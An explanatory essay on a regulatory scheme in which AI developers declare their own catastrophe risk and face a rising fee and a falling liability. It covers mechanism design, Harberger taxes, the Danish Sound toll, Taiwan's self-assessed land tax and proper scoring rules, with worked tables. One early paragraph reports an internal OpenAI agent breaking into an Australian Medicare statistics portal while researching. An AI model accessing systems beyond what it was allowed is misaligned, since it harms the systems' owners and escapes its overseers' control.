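# Self-Declared AI Risk with Risk-Based Fees and Liability Tied to the Declaration

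## What is a self-assessed risk declaration, and why attach both a fee and a liability to it?

A self-assessed risk declaration is a company's numerical estimate of the danger of its own activity, filed with a regulator. In artificial intelligence, a developer of advanced models would declare the catastrophic harm that its models might cause over a set period, such as a year. The developer pays an upfront fee that rises with the risk it declares. If the catastrophe then happens, the developer also owes a liability, which is larger the lower the risk it declared. Together, the fee and the liability are meant to make an honest estimate the cheapest one for the developer to file.

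The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and will use it to their own advantage. An early example, *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980), considers a regulator who does not know what it costs each firm to cut its emissions. If the regulator asks, firms will probably exaggerate. So the regulator announces in advance a formula that turns each firm's answer into a tax, chosen so that the truth is the firm's best answer. Each firm's tax equals the damage from all firms' pollution plus the costs that the other firms bear, adjusted by an amount that does not depend on the firm's own answer. The firm then faces the full social cost of what it does and gains nothing by misstating its own costs. The model assumes that the regulator can observe each firm's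 emissions exactly and at no cost. A regulator of AI catastrophes has much less evidence, because in most years no catastrophe occurs.

### The information problem

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this information stays inside the company, and lists such gaps among the main obstacles for policymakers. The gap is widest for models that a company runs only internally. Laws in California and New York require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine what internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

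In 2026, OpenAI knew for about four weeks that one of its agents had breached an Australian government website before it told the government. On 19 June, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency confirmed the weakness five days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported. The harm was small, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the delay may not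 have been deliberate.

Developers also have reasons to sound safe. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a company that reports dangers may damage its reputation, expose itself to lawsuits and lose ground to competitors who keep quiet. A duty to disclose test results may also deter some companies from testing rigorously. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly warns that without legal protection, those who discover a risk may have strong reasons to suppress it.

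The usual remedies are safe harbours, which shield a company from liability for what it discloses, and sanctions for misreporting. Kolt and colleagues suggest both. A safe harbour removes that liability, but disclosing a high risk is still bad for business. Sanctions work well enough for facts, such as whether a test took place, but badly for probabilities. If a developer privately believes that it runs a 2% risk and files 0.1%, an inspector has nothing to check the filing against. To punish the company, the regulator would have to prove what its managers believed. A declaration scheme avoids the need for that proof by attaching a fee and a liability to every number the developer might file and letting it choose.

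### One developer's year

Suppose a fictional developer, Tarn, falls under such a scheme. The regulator defines the event as an incident between 1 January and 31 December in which Tarn's models cause at least $1 billion of damage to outsiders. It also publishes two schedules, which set the fee and the liability for each possible declaration. Tarn's safety staff estimate from their test results that the event has a 2% chance of happening. This is Tarn's believed risk, p. Its managers then choose the number to file, which is the declaration, q. Only the fee and liability attached to q give them a reason to make it equal to p.

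In January, Tarn pays the fee for the q it has chosen, then trains and sells models as before. After the year ends, the regulator checks whether the event occurred. If it did, Tarn owes the amount the liability schedule sets for its declared q. If it did not, Tarn owes nothing more, and the regulator keeps the fee.

In January Tarn cannot know how the year will turn out, so it compares the possible declarations by their expected cost. It calculates this by multiplying what it would pay in each outcome by the probability it gives that outcome, then adding the results. A 2% chance of owing $3.9 billion, for example, has an expected cost of $78 million. The table gives the expected cost of five declarations, using invented figures. The fee is $10 million for each percentage point declared, and the liability falls by $0.7 billion each time the declaration doubles.

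| Declared probability (q) | Fee | Liability if the event happens | Expected liability, at Tarn's 2% | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 million | $5.3 billion | $106 million | $111 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $4.6 billion | $92 million | $102 million |
| 2% | $20 million | $3.9 billion | $78 million | $98 million |
| 4% | $40 million | $3.2 billion | $64 million | $104 million |
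| 8% | $80 million | $2.5 billion | $50 million | $130 million |

If there were only a fee, Tarn would declare a risk of 0.5%, or zero if the rules allowed it, because a higher number would cost more and bring nothing in return. If there were only liability, Tarn would declare 8%, or 100% if it could, because a higher number would cost nothing to declare and would reduce its liability. A developer that believed its risk was 5% or 0.1% would file the same numbers, so the regulator would learn nothing from either filing.

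When developers face both the fee and the liability, those with different beliefs about their risk declare different levels. Raising its declaration from 1% to 2% adds $10 million to Tarn's fee but cuts its expected liability by $14 million, so Tarn does it. Going from 2% to 4% cuts the expected liability by another $14 million but adds $20 million to the fee, so Tarn stops at 2%. A developer that believed its risk was 4% would expect each of these steps to cut its liability by $28 million, so it would go on to 4%.

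Economists call a scheme like this incentive-compatible, or truthful, because a company minimizes its expected cost by declaring the risk it believes is right. The declaration can still be wrong. If Tarn's staff believe the chance of a catastrophe is 2% when it is really 10%, Tarn still expects to pay least by filing 2%. A catastrophe wouldn't prove that Tarn lied either, since events with a 2% chance happen about once in fifty tries.

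The result also depends on getting the rates right. If the liability fell by $1.4 billion with each doubling instead of $0.7 billion, moving from 2% to 4% would cut Tarn's expected liability by $28 million and add $20 million to its fee, so Tarn would overstate its risk. Tarn's choice doesn't depend on whether the money goes to victims or to the treasury. Any ordinary compensation that Tarn would owe regardless of its declaration doesn't affect the choice either, because it adds the same amount to every row and leaves the ranking unchanged.

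Over-declaring may do harm even when it seems cautious, as an example from banking suggests. American banks must report transactions they find suspicious, and Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled what they do when the government fines them for missing a case of money laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer. If the fine is high enough, banks report everything. The reports then carry no information, and in the model the government catches no more launderers than it would if the banks reported nothing. One of his remedies is a fee for each report, which gives banks a reason to hold back the doubtful ones.

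In the United States, fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Takáts claims only that these figures are consistent with his model, and they can't support much more than that, since much else changed in American law enforcement after September 2001. But the logic applies quite directly to AI. If every developer declares a 50% risk to be safe, a regulator with only a few inspectors can't tell from the declarations where to send them.

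The fee discourages high declarations of risk, and the liability discourages low ones. Other self-declaration schemes discourage low figures by different means. Under a Harberger tax, for instance, owners declare the taxable value of their property, and anyone may buy it at that price. A catastrophic risk has no buyers, so later liability is needed to discourage low declarations.

### A probability or an amount

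Tarn could instead declare an amount of harm, D, rather than the probability of an event. Suppose it declares $500 million and pays a proportional fee. If its models later cause $2 billion of damage, it owes an additional sum based on the $1.5 billion above its declaration, perhaps with a multiplier. If they cause $300 million, it owes nothing more.

Asking a developer to declare an amount of harm instead of a probability changes its incentives. If asked for the probability of a defined event, the developer has one honest answer, the probability it believes, but an amount has to summarize a range of possible outcomes. Suppose Tarn's staff see a 98% chance of no serious harm, a 1.5% chance of $1 billion in harm and a 0.5% chance of $10 billion. The most likely amount is zero, the worst is $10 billion, and the average is $65 million, although none of the three outcomes would produce that amount.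 Any of these figures could pass for an honest declaration unless the regulator specifies which one it wants. Even then, the fee and the multiplier may make a different figure the cheapest to declare.

Declaring a probability has its own weakness because every incident above the threshold counts as the same event. An incident that costs $1.1 billion and one that costs $100 billion both trigger the liability in Tarn's schedule, and Tarn has no reason to tell the regulator that its bad cases are mostly of the larger kind. A regulator could ask for several probabilities, each for a different size of harm. A declared amount accounts for size from the start, and both moderate and very large harms test it.

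### What the scheme takes for granted

Either version needs someone to notice the harm, trace it to a developer and make that developer pay. Both also work best under strict liability, where a developer may have to pay for harm it caused even if it took all due care. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, explains that under the ordinary standard of negligence, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. If Tarn expects a court to excuse it half the time under negligence, its expected liability halves in every row of the table, and the cheapest risk to declare drops from 2% to 1%.

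Doubt about the cause of a harm has the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms from AI can be diffuse, delayed and hard to trace to a design choice, and that responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the firm that deployed it or the user. If Tarn thinks nobody would trace half of its possible catastrophes back to it, it will again file 1%. The Medicare breach became known because OpenAI searched its own records and wrote to the agency. A scheme that relies on developers to report the events that make them liable would give them a new reason not to look for those events.

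The limit on what a developer can pay may be the most serious difficulty. Suppose that Tarn has only $2.5 billion to lose. The liability column then reads $2.5 billion in every row, so a higher declaration no longer reduces Tarn's liability, and Tarn again does best by declaring the lowest number allowed. Lawyers call a party in this position judgment-proof. Another Lawfare article questions whether any single AI firm could cover a catastrophe as large as or larger than Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage. Mandatory insurance or money deposited in advance would extend the range of harms a developer could pay for, up to a point, but human extinction would leave no one to collect. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that developers who cause a smaller harm should be liable for the uninsurable risk it reveals. A declaration scheme could similarly have developers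 declare the chance of a smaller harm that they could pay for, but the regulator would then have to infer the risk of a larger one.

Developers may also know too little to declare a number, even if they know much more than the regulator. The safety frameworks that leading companies publish typically lack explicit quantitative thresholds for risk, unlike their counterparts in aviation and nuclear power, and researchers cannot yet give firm numerical assurances about how a model will behave.

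Perhaps partly for that reason, nobody seems to have proposed the whole arrangement for AI. Far from exhaustive searches, repeated in December 2026, found no law or published proposal that combines a developer's own risk declaration with a fee that rises and a liability that falls as the declared risk increases. The parts exist separately. Trout (2024) proposes charging developers a risk-priced fee for each large training run, but recommends basing it on computing power. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

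## What happened when owners set their own taxable values?

Governments that tax property face much the same problem as a regulator of AI developers. Owners know what their property is worth to them but have a strong incentive to understate it to the tax office. Since the sixteenth century, rulers and economists have repeatedly turned to a system that lets owners declare any value, taxes them on it, and lets someone else buy the property at that price. Taiwan ran such a system for more than twenty years, and most landowners still declared too little.

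### The Harberger tax

Economists call the modern version a Harberger tax, after Arnold Harberger, who proposed it at a 1962 conference in Santiago, Chile. Harberger (1965), in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, wanted governments to tax farms and houses at their true value without leaving room for corruption. Each owner would declare a value, the government would publish it, and the owner would have to sell to anyone who offered, say, 20% more. He called this scheme "simple and essentially foolproof", but the 20% margin lets owners understate somewhat. An owner who would not sell her farm for less than $120,000 can declare $100,000 and lose nothing if she has to sell.

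Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, removed the margin. An owner lists each of her possessions in a public register at a value she chooses and pays a fixed percentage of that value in tax every year. Anyone may buy the item at the listed value, and she cannot refuse. Harberger mainly wanted to raise revenue, whereas Posner and Weyl want property to pass to whoever values it most. Owners tend to hold out for more than they would accept, which blocks some sales that would benefit both sides.

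An owner who declares a low value pays less tax but may have to sell for less than the property is worth to her, while declaring a high value means more tax but a profit if someone buys. Suppose a house is worth $100,000 to its owner, and in any year there is a 30% chance that someone would pay that much for it. Each extra $10,000 on the price lowers that chance by five percentage points. The table shows the owner's expected cost for the year at three tax rates. This cost is the tax minus her expected gain from a sale above $100,000, or plus her expected loss from a sale below it.

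| Declared price | Chance of a sale | Expected cost at 10% tax | Expected cost at 30% tax | Expected cost at 40% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 40% | $16,000 | $32,000 | $40,000 |
| $90,000 | 35% | $12,500 | $30,500 | $39,500 |
| $100,000 | 30% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| $110,000 | 25% | $8,500 | $30,500 | $41,500 |
| $120,000 | 20% | $8,000 | $32,000 | $44,000 |
| $130,000 | 15% | $8,500 | $34,500 | $47,500 |

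The owner does best by declaring $120,000 at a 10% tax, which overstates her value, and $90,000 at a 40% tax, which understates it. She declares her true value only at 30%, where the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at that price. Adding a dollar to the price then costs her 30 cents in tax and brings in an average of 30 cents from buyers. Posner and Weyl use the same 30% figures to explain why the two rates have to match.

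Suppose an owner values her property at v and declares a price P, the tax rate is t, and the chance that a buyer will pay P is π(P). Her expected cost is tP − π(P)(P − v), which is lowest where t = π(P) + π′(P)(P − v). Here π′(P) is the rate at which the chance of a sale changes as the price rises. If she declares her true value, so that P = v, the last term is zero and the condition becomes t = π(v).

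The chance of finding a buyer at an honest price differs between owners, even owners of identical houses. A neighbour who values her house at $120,000 has only a 20% chance of finding a buyer at that price, so a 30% tax is too high for her, and she does best to declare $110,000. Posner and Weyl concede that no single rate can be exactly right when the authorities do not know what each owner's property is worth to her.

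They do not aim for complete honesty anyway, because a high tax discourages owners from improving what they own. In one of their examples, an owner could spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000. With a 30% tax, she would pay $30,000 more in tax and keep only $70,000 of the increase, so she would not invest. She would invest if the tax were 10%, because she would keep $90,000.

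The lower rate brings back some overpricing, but the harm grows with the square of the overpricing. With no tax, the owner in the table would ask $30,000 too much. A 10% tax cuts that excess by a third, to $20,000, and the harm by five-ninths. Posner and Weyl therefore favour rates well below the chance of a sale, even though declared values would then usually be too high. They cite an estimate that about 2.5% a year would suit many factories, houses and natural resources.

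### The Danish king's toll

From 1567, the Danish Crown applied a similar rule to cargo. Foreign ships sailing through the Sound, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, owed 1–2% of their cargo's value. The skipper stated the value, and the king could buy the cargo for that sum. History Today's *Elsinore and the Danish Sound Dues* calls this the best possible way to get an honest statement, provided the king had the force to carry out the purchase.

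Haan, Heijnen and colleagues (2008) came to a different conclusion in *De speltheorie van de Sonttol* ("The game theory of the Sound toll"). In their model, the skipper knows the cargo's value, v, and states a value, m. Without inspecting the ship, the king either collects a toll of tm, where t is the toll rate, or buys the cargo at the stated price and gains v − m. In the simplest equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour), skippers state v/(1+t), a little less than the true value. The king then gains the same amount from the toll as from buying, and he buys a random share of cargoes, t/(1+t), regardless of the values stated.

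If the toll is 2% and a cargo is worth 10,000 thalers, the skipper states about 9,804. The king makes about 196 thalers whether he taxes the cargo or buys it, and he buys roughly one cargo in 51. At those odds, the skipper has the same expected cost whatever he states, so he has no financial reason to state the true value. A lower figure saves him a little toll on each of fifty voyages, but on average he loses the total saved when the king buys the cargo on the fifty-first. In the abstract of a later paper, *Sound taxation* (2012), Haan and colleagues write that the rule "does not induce truth-telling".

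The king could still collect 2% on average by charging about 2.04%. That was good enough for a treasury, which needs revenue more than accurate values, but a safety regulator needs the accurate values. It could correct the stated ones only if everyone understated by the same known proportion. The model has many other, more complicated equilibria in which the king's average revenue is the same but the stated values do not follow this simple rule. The king would also have needed somewhere to store the cargoes he bought and someone to sell them to.

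### Taiwan's landowners

Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China, proposed a land tax in 1905 based on values that landowners declared themselves. The government would tax the land at the declared value or, if that was too low, buy the land at that price. Progress and Poverty's *Henry George and Sun Yat-sen* gives his proposed starting rate as 1% and quotes his reasoning that owners who declared too little would fear losing their land.

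If the state picked plots at random, as the king does in the model of the Sound toll, a 1% tax would require it to buy about one plot in a hundred every year. In April 1912 Sun said he feared the government could not afford to buy back all the land in the country, according to Taiwan Today's *Dr. Sun Yat-sen's Land Program and the Nationalization of Land* (1952). He did not think it needed to, since the purchases were mainly a threat. But the threat is weak if many owners declare too little at once and the state can afford to buy out only a few.

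Sun's party, the Kuomintang, included the scheme in its 1924 programme for national reconstruction. In 1954, after losing the mainland, its government passed a law for urban land in Taiwan. Taiwan Today reports that officials began enforcing the law on a trial basis two years later, on 19,200 hectares in 60 areas where city planning had started. They taxed land at its declared value and could buy it at that value. The state also paid owners the declared value if it took their land for a public project (condemnation).

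Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, found in data from this regime for 1954 to 1977 that most landowners declared less than the market value of their land. His main explanation is that the chance of condemnation was much lower than the tax rate. The declarations were at least as far below what the land was worth to its owners, because an owner who has not sold usually values her land at the market price or more.

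Chang calls the owners' choice rational, and a simple example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the tax is 2% a year and the chance of condemnation is 0.5%. Declaring another $1,000 costs the owner $20 in tax and adds only $5 to her expected compensation. This holds for every additional $1,000, because the state builds a road where it needs one, whatever the owners along the route have declared. Her expected cost is tP + π(v − P), where π, the chance of condemnation, is now fixed. If t is greater than π, she should declare as little as the law allows, and if t is smaller, as much as it allows. If they are equal, every declaration costs the same. A private buyer, by contrast, is more likely to buy at a lower price, which is why the costs in the earlier table are lowest in the middle.

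Chang's study covers one country, and comparing tax rates with condemnation rates cannot rule out other reasons for low declarations, such as a general habit of underpaying tax. But it is the best available evidence on how owners behave under such a rule over many years, and they declared too little, as the arithmetic predicts. Most owners gained from declaring low values, but the few whose land the state took lost money. Chang writes on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that his studies of Taiwan showed systematic under-compensation.

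Taiwan has since partly returned to official valuation. Landowners still declare a value, but the Kaohsiung City Government tells them to refer to values that local governments publish.

### Penalties on both sides

Epstein (2014), in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems*, argues that any workable self-assessment scheme "must bite both ways". Tarn, the fictional AI developer, has to face both a fee and a liability for the same reason. Taiwan met this requirement in principle, since a high declaration meant more tax and a low one meant less compensation. But owners were too unlikely to face the lower compensation for it to balance the tax.

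The state could have offset the incentive to declare a low value by paying more compensation for condemned property. With a 2% tax and a 0.5% chance of condemnation, it would have had to pay an extra $4,000 for every extra $1,000 declared. Even then, because the chance of condemnation is fixed, the owner would only have become indifferent between declarations, like the skipper in the Sound.

Another possible repair is to ask for the declaration only when a taking is already likely. Bell and Parchomovsky (2007) propose such a plan in *Taking Compensation Private*. The government first announces that it wants a property, and the owner then names her price. If the government decides not to buy at that price, the owner pays property tax based on it, and for the rest of her life she cannot sell for less without paying the government the shortfall. In their example, a family values a house at $400,000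 although its market value is $300,000. The family may lose the house for too little if it asks for less than $400,000, but asking for more may leave it with a high tax bill and a house that is hard to sell. Bell and Parchomovsky do not claim that these incentives balance exactly. They also separate what the owner pays from what the government receives, because a government might otherwise announce takings it does not intend to carry out, just to raise tax revenue.

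Epstein also requires that a scheme give the right incentives to whoever can force the sale. He thinks constraining both sides is much harder than constraining one, and he observes that the recent academic interest in self-assessment has not led to a single experiment in any active property market.

### Declaring the cost of an injury

In 1982 the legal scholar Saul Levmore extended self-assessment from property to tort law, which covers compensation for harm. The economist Robin Hanson sketched one version in a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A court that awards damages for a car crash looks mostly at provable financial costs and largely ignores pain or lost leisure. Hanson would have each person declare in advance how much various injuries would cost her. She would pay a tax based on those amounts and on official estimates of how often such injuries happen. If a court later found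 someone at fault for injuring her, she could recover the amount she had declared.

Hanson's tax has the same difficulty as Taiwan's, because an injury is no more likely for someone who has declared a high cost. If the tax equals the declared loss times the chance of recovering it, a person gets back on average what she pays in, whatever she declares. If the tax is lower, she profits from exaggerating and might even welcome a minor accident. One reader replied to Hanson that he had invented insurance. The comparison is fair, and most people would rather be insured for what they would really lose, which gives them a reason to declare the right sum. But that reason comes from their dislike of risk, not from the tax itself.

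Shipping law contains a simpler version. Under the US Carriage of Goods by Sea Act of 1936, a carrier that loses or damages cargo owes at most $500 per package unless the shipper declared the nature and value of the goods before they were loaded. Carriers can charge more for cargo with a higher declared value, so a shipper of machine parts may accept the limit while a shipper of watches declares their value and pays more. The Act discourages exaggeration by limiting recovery to actual damage. Declared AI risk is harder to check, because a court can work out what lost cargo was worth but not how probable a catastrophe was.

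In both schemes, the person who declares is the possible victim, who pays more now to receive more later. An AI developer would be the possible injurer and would pay more now to owe less later. The trade-off is the same, but the victim at least has some idea what her own loss would be.

### Buyers and accidents

A buyer can test a declared price at any time, and has good reason to look for low ones because they are bargains. With many possible buyers, an owner who declares her house at half its value may lose it within a week. The test is weaker if there is only one plausible buyer. Posner and Weyl point out that that buyer and the owner could agree on a low declaration and share the tax savings, although the buyer would always be tempted to break the agreement and buy the property at the low price.

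Only an accident tests a declared risk, and a false declaration does not make an accident more likely. Suppose Tarn believes its risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year but declares 0.5%. If 2% is correct, it has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. A developer whose risk is 0.5% has a 95% chance, so ten years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a declaration of 0.5% is true. Tarn's chance of having had a catastrophe would reach one half only after about 34 years. In the meantime, nobody can make money by noticing that its declaration is too low, as a buyer could with a house. An inspector cannot establish Tarn's true risk either. Haan and colleagues extend their model to income tax, where auditors check a random share of returns, but an audit can establish what a taxpayer earned.

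The penalty for declaring a low price is also easy to collect, because the owner forfeits the property itself. The king could always take a cargo within range of his guns. But because AI accidents are rare, a developer's liability has to be much larger than its yearly fee, and may then be more than the developer can pay.

Property schemes also have the advantage that authorities can observe how often declarations are tested. Posner and Weyl suggest setting the tax largely by how often each kind of asset changes hands, and Taiwan's government could count its own condemnations. With AI, the developer knows the probability of the test but the regulator does not, so the regulator cannot set a matching rate. It needs a fee and a liability that make honesty cheapest for a developer whether its risk is 0.5% or 5%. A flat rate like those used for land and cargo cannot do this.

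## Which fees and liabilities make an honest probability the cheapest to declare?

A declaration scheme can avoid the extreme answers that a flat land tax produced if the price of protection from liability rises with the declared risk. Suppose Tarn believes its risk is 2% and is considering declaring slightly more. If each dollar off its liability adds exactly two cents to its fee, Tarn has no reason to change its declaration. A developer that believes its risk is 3% values a dollar off its liability at three cents, so it declares more, while one that believes its risk is 1% values it at one cent and declares less.

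So the rule is that, at any declaration q, a dollar off the liability should cost q dollars in fees. In algebra, a developer that believes p and declares q has an expected cost of F(q) + pL(q), where F is the fee schedule and L the liability schedule. This cost is lowest where a small change in q makes no difference to it, which means F′(q) + pL′(q) = 0. For an honest developer that point has to fall at q = p. The regulator does not know p, so the equation has to hold for every p it might meet:

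F′(q) = −qL′(q)

Under this condition, the slope of the expected cost is (q − p) × (−L′(q)). The liability falls as q rises, so −L′(q) is positive. The expected cost therefore falls until q reaches p and rises after that, so the honest declaration is the cheapest of all possible declarations.

The developer's belief p has dropped out of the condition, so the regulator can publish both schedules without knowing anything about any developer. Under a Harberger tax, by contrast, the right rate for each owner depended on her own chance of finding a buyer. The condition also links the two schedules. Once the regulator has chosen one, the other follows, apart from a constant. (All this applies to a declared probability, since a declared amount of harm obeys a different condition.)

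### A proportional fee

The simplest fee is proportional, F = tq. Its slope is t everywhere, so the liability must have a slope of −t/q, and the only schedule with that slope is

L(q) = L₀ + t ln(1/q)

where ln is the natural logarithm and L₀ is whatever a developer would owe after declaring 100%. Each time the declaration halves, the liability grows by the same amount, about 0.69t. Tarn's first table used this schedule with t at $1 billion, which is why its liability fell by $0.7 billion with each doubling.

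Suppose t is $10 billion, so the fee is $100 million per percentage point, and L₀ is zero. A developer that believes its risk is 1% and declares 1% pays $100 million and would owe about $46 billion after a catastrophe, so its expected cost is about $561 million. The table compares this with the expected costs of other declarations and the expected costs for developers with lower and higher risk.

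| Declared probability | Fee | Liability | Expected cost if it believes 0.5% | Expected cost if it believes 1% | Expected cost if it believes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $69.1 billion | $355 million | $701 million | $3,464 million |
| 0.5% | $50 million | $53.0 billion | $315 million | $580 million | $2,699 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $46.1 billion | $330 million | $561 million | $2,403 million |
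| 2% | $200 million | $39.1 billion | $396 million | $591 million | $2,156 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $30.0 billion | $650 million | $800 million | $1,998 million |

Under the same fee and liability schedules, each developer does best by declaring its honest probability. The developer with a 1% risk would lose about $140 million by declaring 0.1%, but only $19 million by declaring 0.5%. The smaller loss may not outweigh other reasons for sounding safe.

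The liability grows without limit as the declaration approaches zero, so the regulator also needs to set a lowest permitted declaration, say 0.1%. Developers that believe their risk is lower would declare 0.1%. The constant L₀ does not affect which declaration is cheapest, so it can even be negative. If the regulator accepts only declarations between 0.1% and 10%, it can subtract $23 billion from every liability in the table. The liability then ranges from $46 billion at 0.1% to zero at 10%, and an honest declaration is still the cheapest.

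A developer that can't pay the largest liability on the schedule may save money by understating its risk, even if it could pay the liability for an honest declaration. Suppose a developer under this reduced schedule believes its risk is 2% and can pay at most $23 billion in liability. If it declares 2%, it pays a $200 million fee and would owe $16 billion, which it can afford, so its expected cost is $522 million. If it declares 0.1%, it pays a $10 million fee and would owe $46 billion, but it can lose only $23 billion. Its expected cost is then $470 million, so it declares 0.1%. Every developer with the same means and a believed risk of up to about 2.6% would do the same. The regulator could restore honesty by halving t, which halves every fee and liability, but a false declaration would then cost the developer only half as much.

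### When the two pressures do not balance

A fee that rises with the declared probability and a liability that falls with it can still make a false declaration the cheapest. Suppose the regulator charges $100 million per percentage point declared and cuts liability by $10 billion per point, from $100 billion at a declaration of zero to nothing at 10%. Each dollar of liability relief then costs one cent, whatever the developer declares. A developer that believes the risk is 0.9% declares zero and one that believes it is 1.1% declares 10%, the same choice that Taiwan's landowners faced. The regulator learns only whether each developer's estimate is above or below 1%.

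A liability inversely proportional to the declaration, L = c/q, looks much better. It is easy to explain, since a developer that declares half as much owes twice as much. With a proportional fee, the expected cost is tq + pc/q, which is lowest at

q = √(pc/t)

The cheapest declaration equals p only when p is c/t. If t is still $10 billion and c is $100 million, c/t is 0.01. A developer that believes the probability is 1% then declares 1%, but one that believes it is 4% declares 2%. Declaring 4% would cost it $400 million in fees and an expected $100 million in liability. Declaring 2% costs $200 million in fees and an expected $200 million in liability, which saves $100 million. A developer that believes the probability is 0.04% declares 0.2%, five times too much, because its expected cost is $40 million if it declares 0.2% and $104 million if it declares 0.04%.

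Under this schedule, a developer declaring a 2% risk pays four cents in extra fees for each further dollar off its liability, instead of the two cents that would make an honest declaration cheapest, so developers stop raising their declarations too early. At 0.2%, a dollar off costs 0.04 cents instead of 0.2, so they raise their declarations too far. Developers who believe their risk is above 1% therefore look safer than they are, and those who believe it is below 1% look more dangerous. A hundredfold difference in believed risk becomes a tenfold difference in declared risk.

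A regulator that knew the formula p = 100q² could read a filing of 2% as a risk of 4%, but it would then read an honest filing of 4% as 16%. A better approach is to build the conversion into the schedules, so that whoever declares 4% gets the fee and liability that used to go with 2%, and likewise for every other number. This gives a fee of $1 billion × √q and a liability of $1 billion ÷ √q, which satisfy the condition. The step is an example of what economists call the revelation principle, by which a scheme that leads people to give predictable false answers can be relabelled so that they give true ones.

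### Paying forecasters to be honest

Statisticians faced the same problem in weather forecasting. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy considered how to pay a weatherman based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. McCarthy wanted a payment rule that would make the weatherman report what he actually believed, as he recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy 1981). Such a rule is now called a proper scoring rule. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage made these rules part of the foundations of subjective probability, the theory of probability as personal belief.

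Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their real belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Tarn's scheme is a scoring rule with costs in place of rewards. The score is −F(q) in a year without a catastrophe and −F(q) − L(q) in a year with one.

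Their main theorem can be shown on a graph for a yes-or-no event, with the developer's believed risk along the bottom and its expected cost up the side. Each possible declaration is a straight line that starts at the fee and has a slope equal to the liability. The developer chooses the declaration whose line is lowest at its believed risk. The scheme is truthful if the lines are all tangents to one curve that bends downwards, with the line for 1% touching it at 1%, the line for 2% at 2%, and so on. The converse also holds, so every truthful scheme has this shape.

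According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general description of proper scoring rules for events with finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery published the complete one in 2007. McCarthy wrote in a letter that the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper affecting the case of two possible outcomes. McCarthy had lost interest by then and "never understood exactly what was at issue". A catastrophe either happens or does not, so it falls under the two-outcome case, but Gneiting and Raftery treat that case separately and give proofs for it.

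One of those proofs concerns a result that Mark Schervish published in 1989, which gives a regulator a practical way to think about the schedules. Suppose the regulator sells coupons that each cancel $1 million of liability, some for $1,000, some for $10,000 and some for $50,000. A developer that believes its risk is 1% expects each coupon to save it $10,000, so it buys every coupon that costs less than that and none that costs more. Declaring a risk of 1% is equivalent to buying those coupons. In terms of coupons, Schervish's result is that every proper schedule is equivalent to a stock of coupons, and that proper schedules differ only in how many coupons are on sale at each price.

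The rule is strictly proper only if there are coupons for sale in every price range, however narrow. Suppose a regulator prefers broad bands and sells only two packages, $10 billion of relief for $50 million and another $10 billion for $200 million. Developers that put their risk below 0.5% buy neither, those between 0.5% and 2% buy the first, and those above 2% buy both. No developer gains by lying about its band, but the regulator cannot distinguish a developer that believes 0.6% from one that believes 1.9%. The bands may still be precise enough for deciding where to send inspectors.

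The quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts the same number of coupons at every price. The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, puts far more at low prices. A proportional fee with its matching liability is almost the same as the logarithmic score when risks are small. With t at $10 billion and a declared risk of 1%, the proportional fee is $100 million, and the exact logarithmic score would charge $100.5 million.

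The number of coupons at low prices matters a lot for rare catastrophes. The next table compares three truthful schedules, each charging $100 million for a declaration of 1%. The last two columns show how much more a false declaration costs a developer that believes the probability is 1%.

| Schedule | Fee | Fall in liability between declarations of 0.1% and 10% | Extra cost of declaring 0.1% | Extra cost of declaring 10% |
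|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $10 billion × q | $46 billion | $140 million | $670 million |
| Square-root | $1 billion × √q | $28 billion | $148 million | $148 million |
| Quadratic | $1,000 billion × q² | $198 billion | $81 million | $8,100 million |

The quadratic schedule is a poor choice here because it requires developers to have about $200 billion to lose, yet it penalizes understatement the least and overstatement enormously. The square-root schedule requires the least money and penalizes both errors equally at 1%, but it penalizes the most dangerous developers less than the logarithmic schedule does. A developer that believed its risk was 10% and declared 1% would lose about $470 million under the square-root schedule and $1.4 billion under the logarithmic one. All three schedules make an honest declaration the cheapest, so a regulator can choose between them based on which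 false declarations it most wants to deter and how much money developers have.

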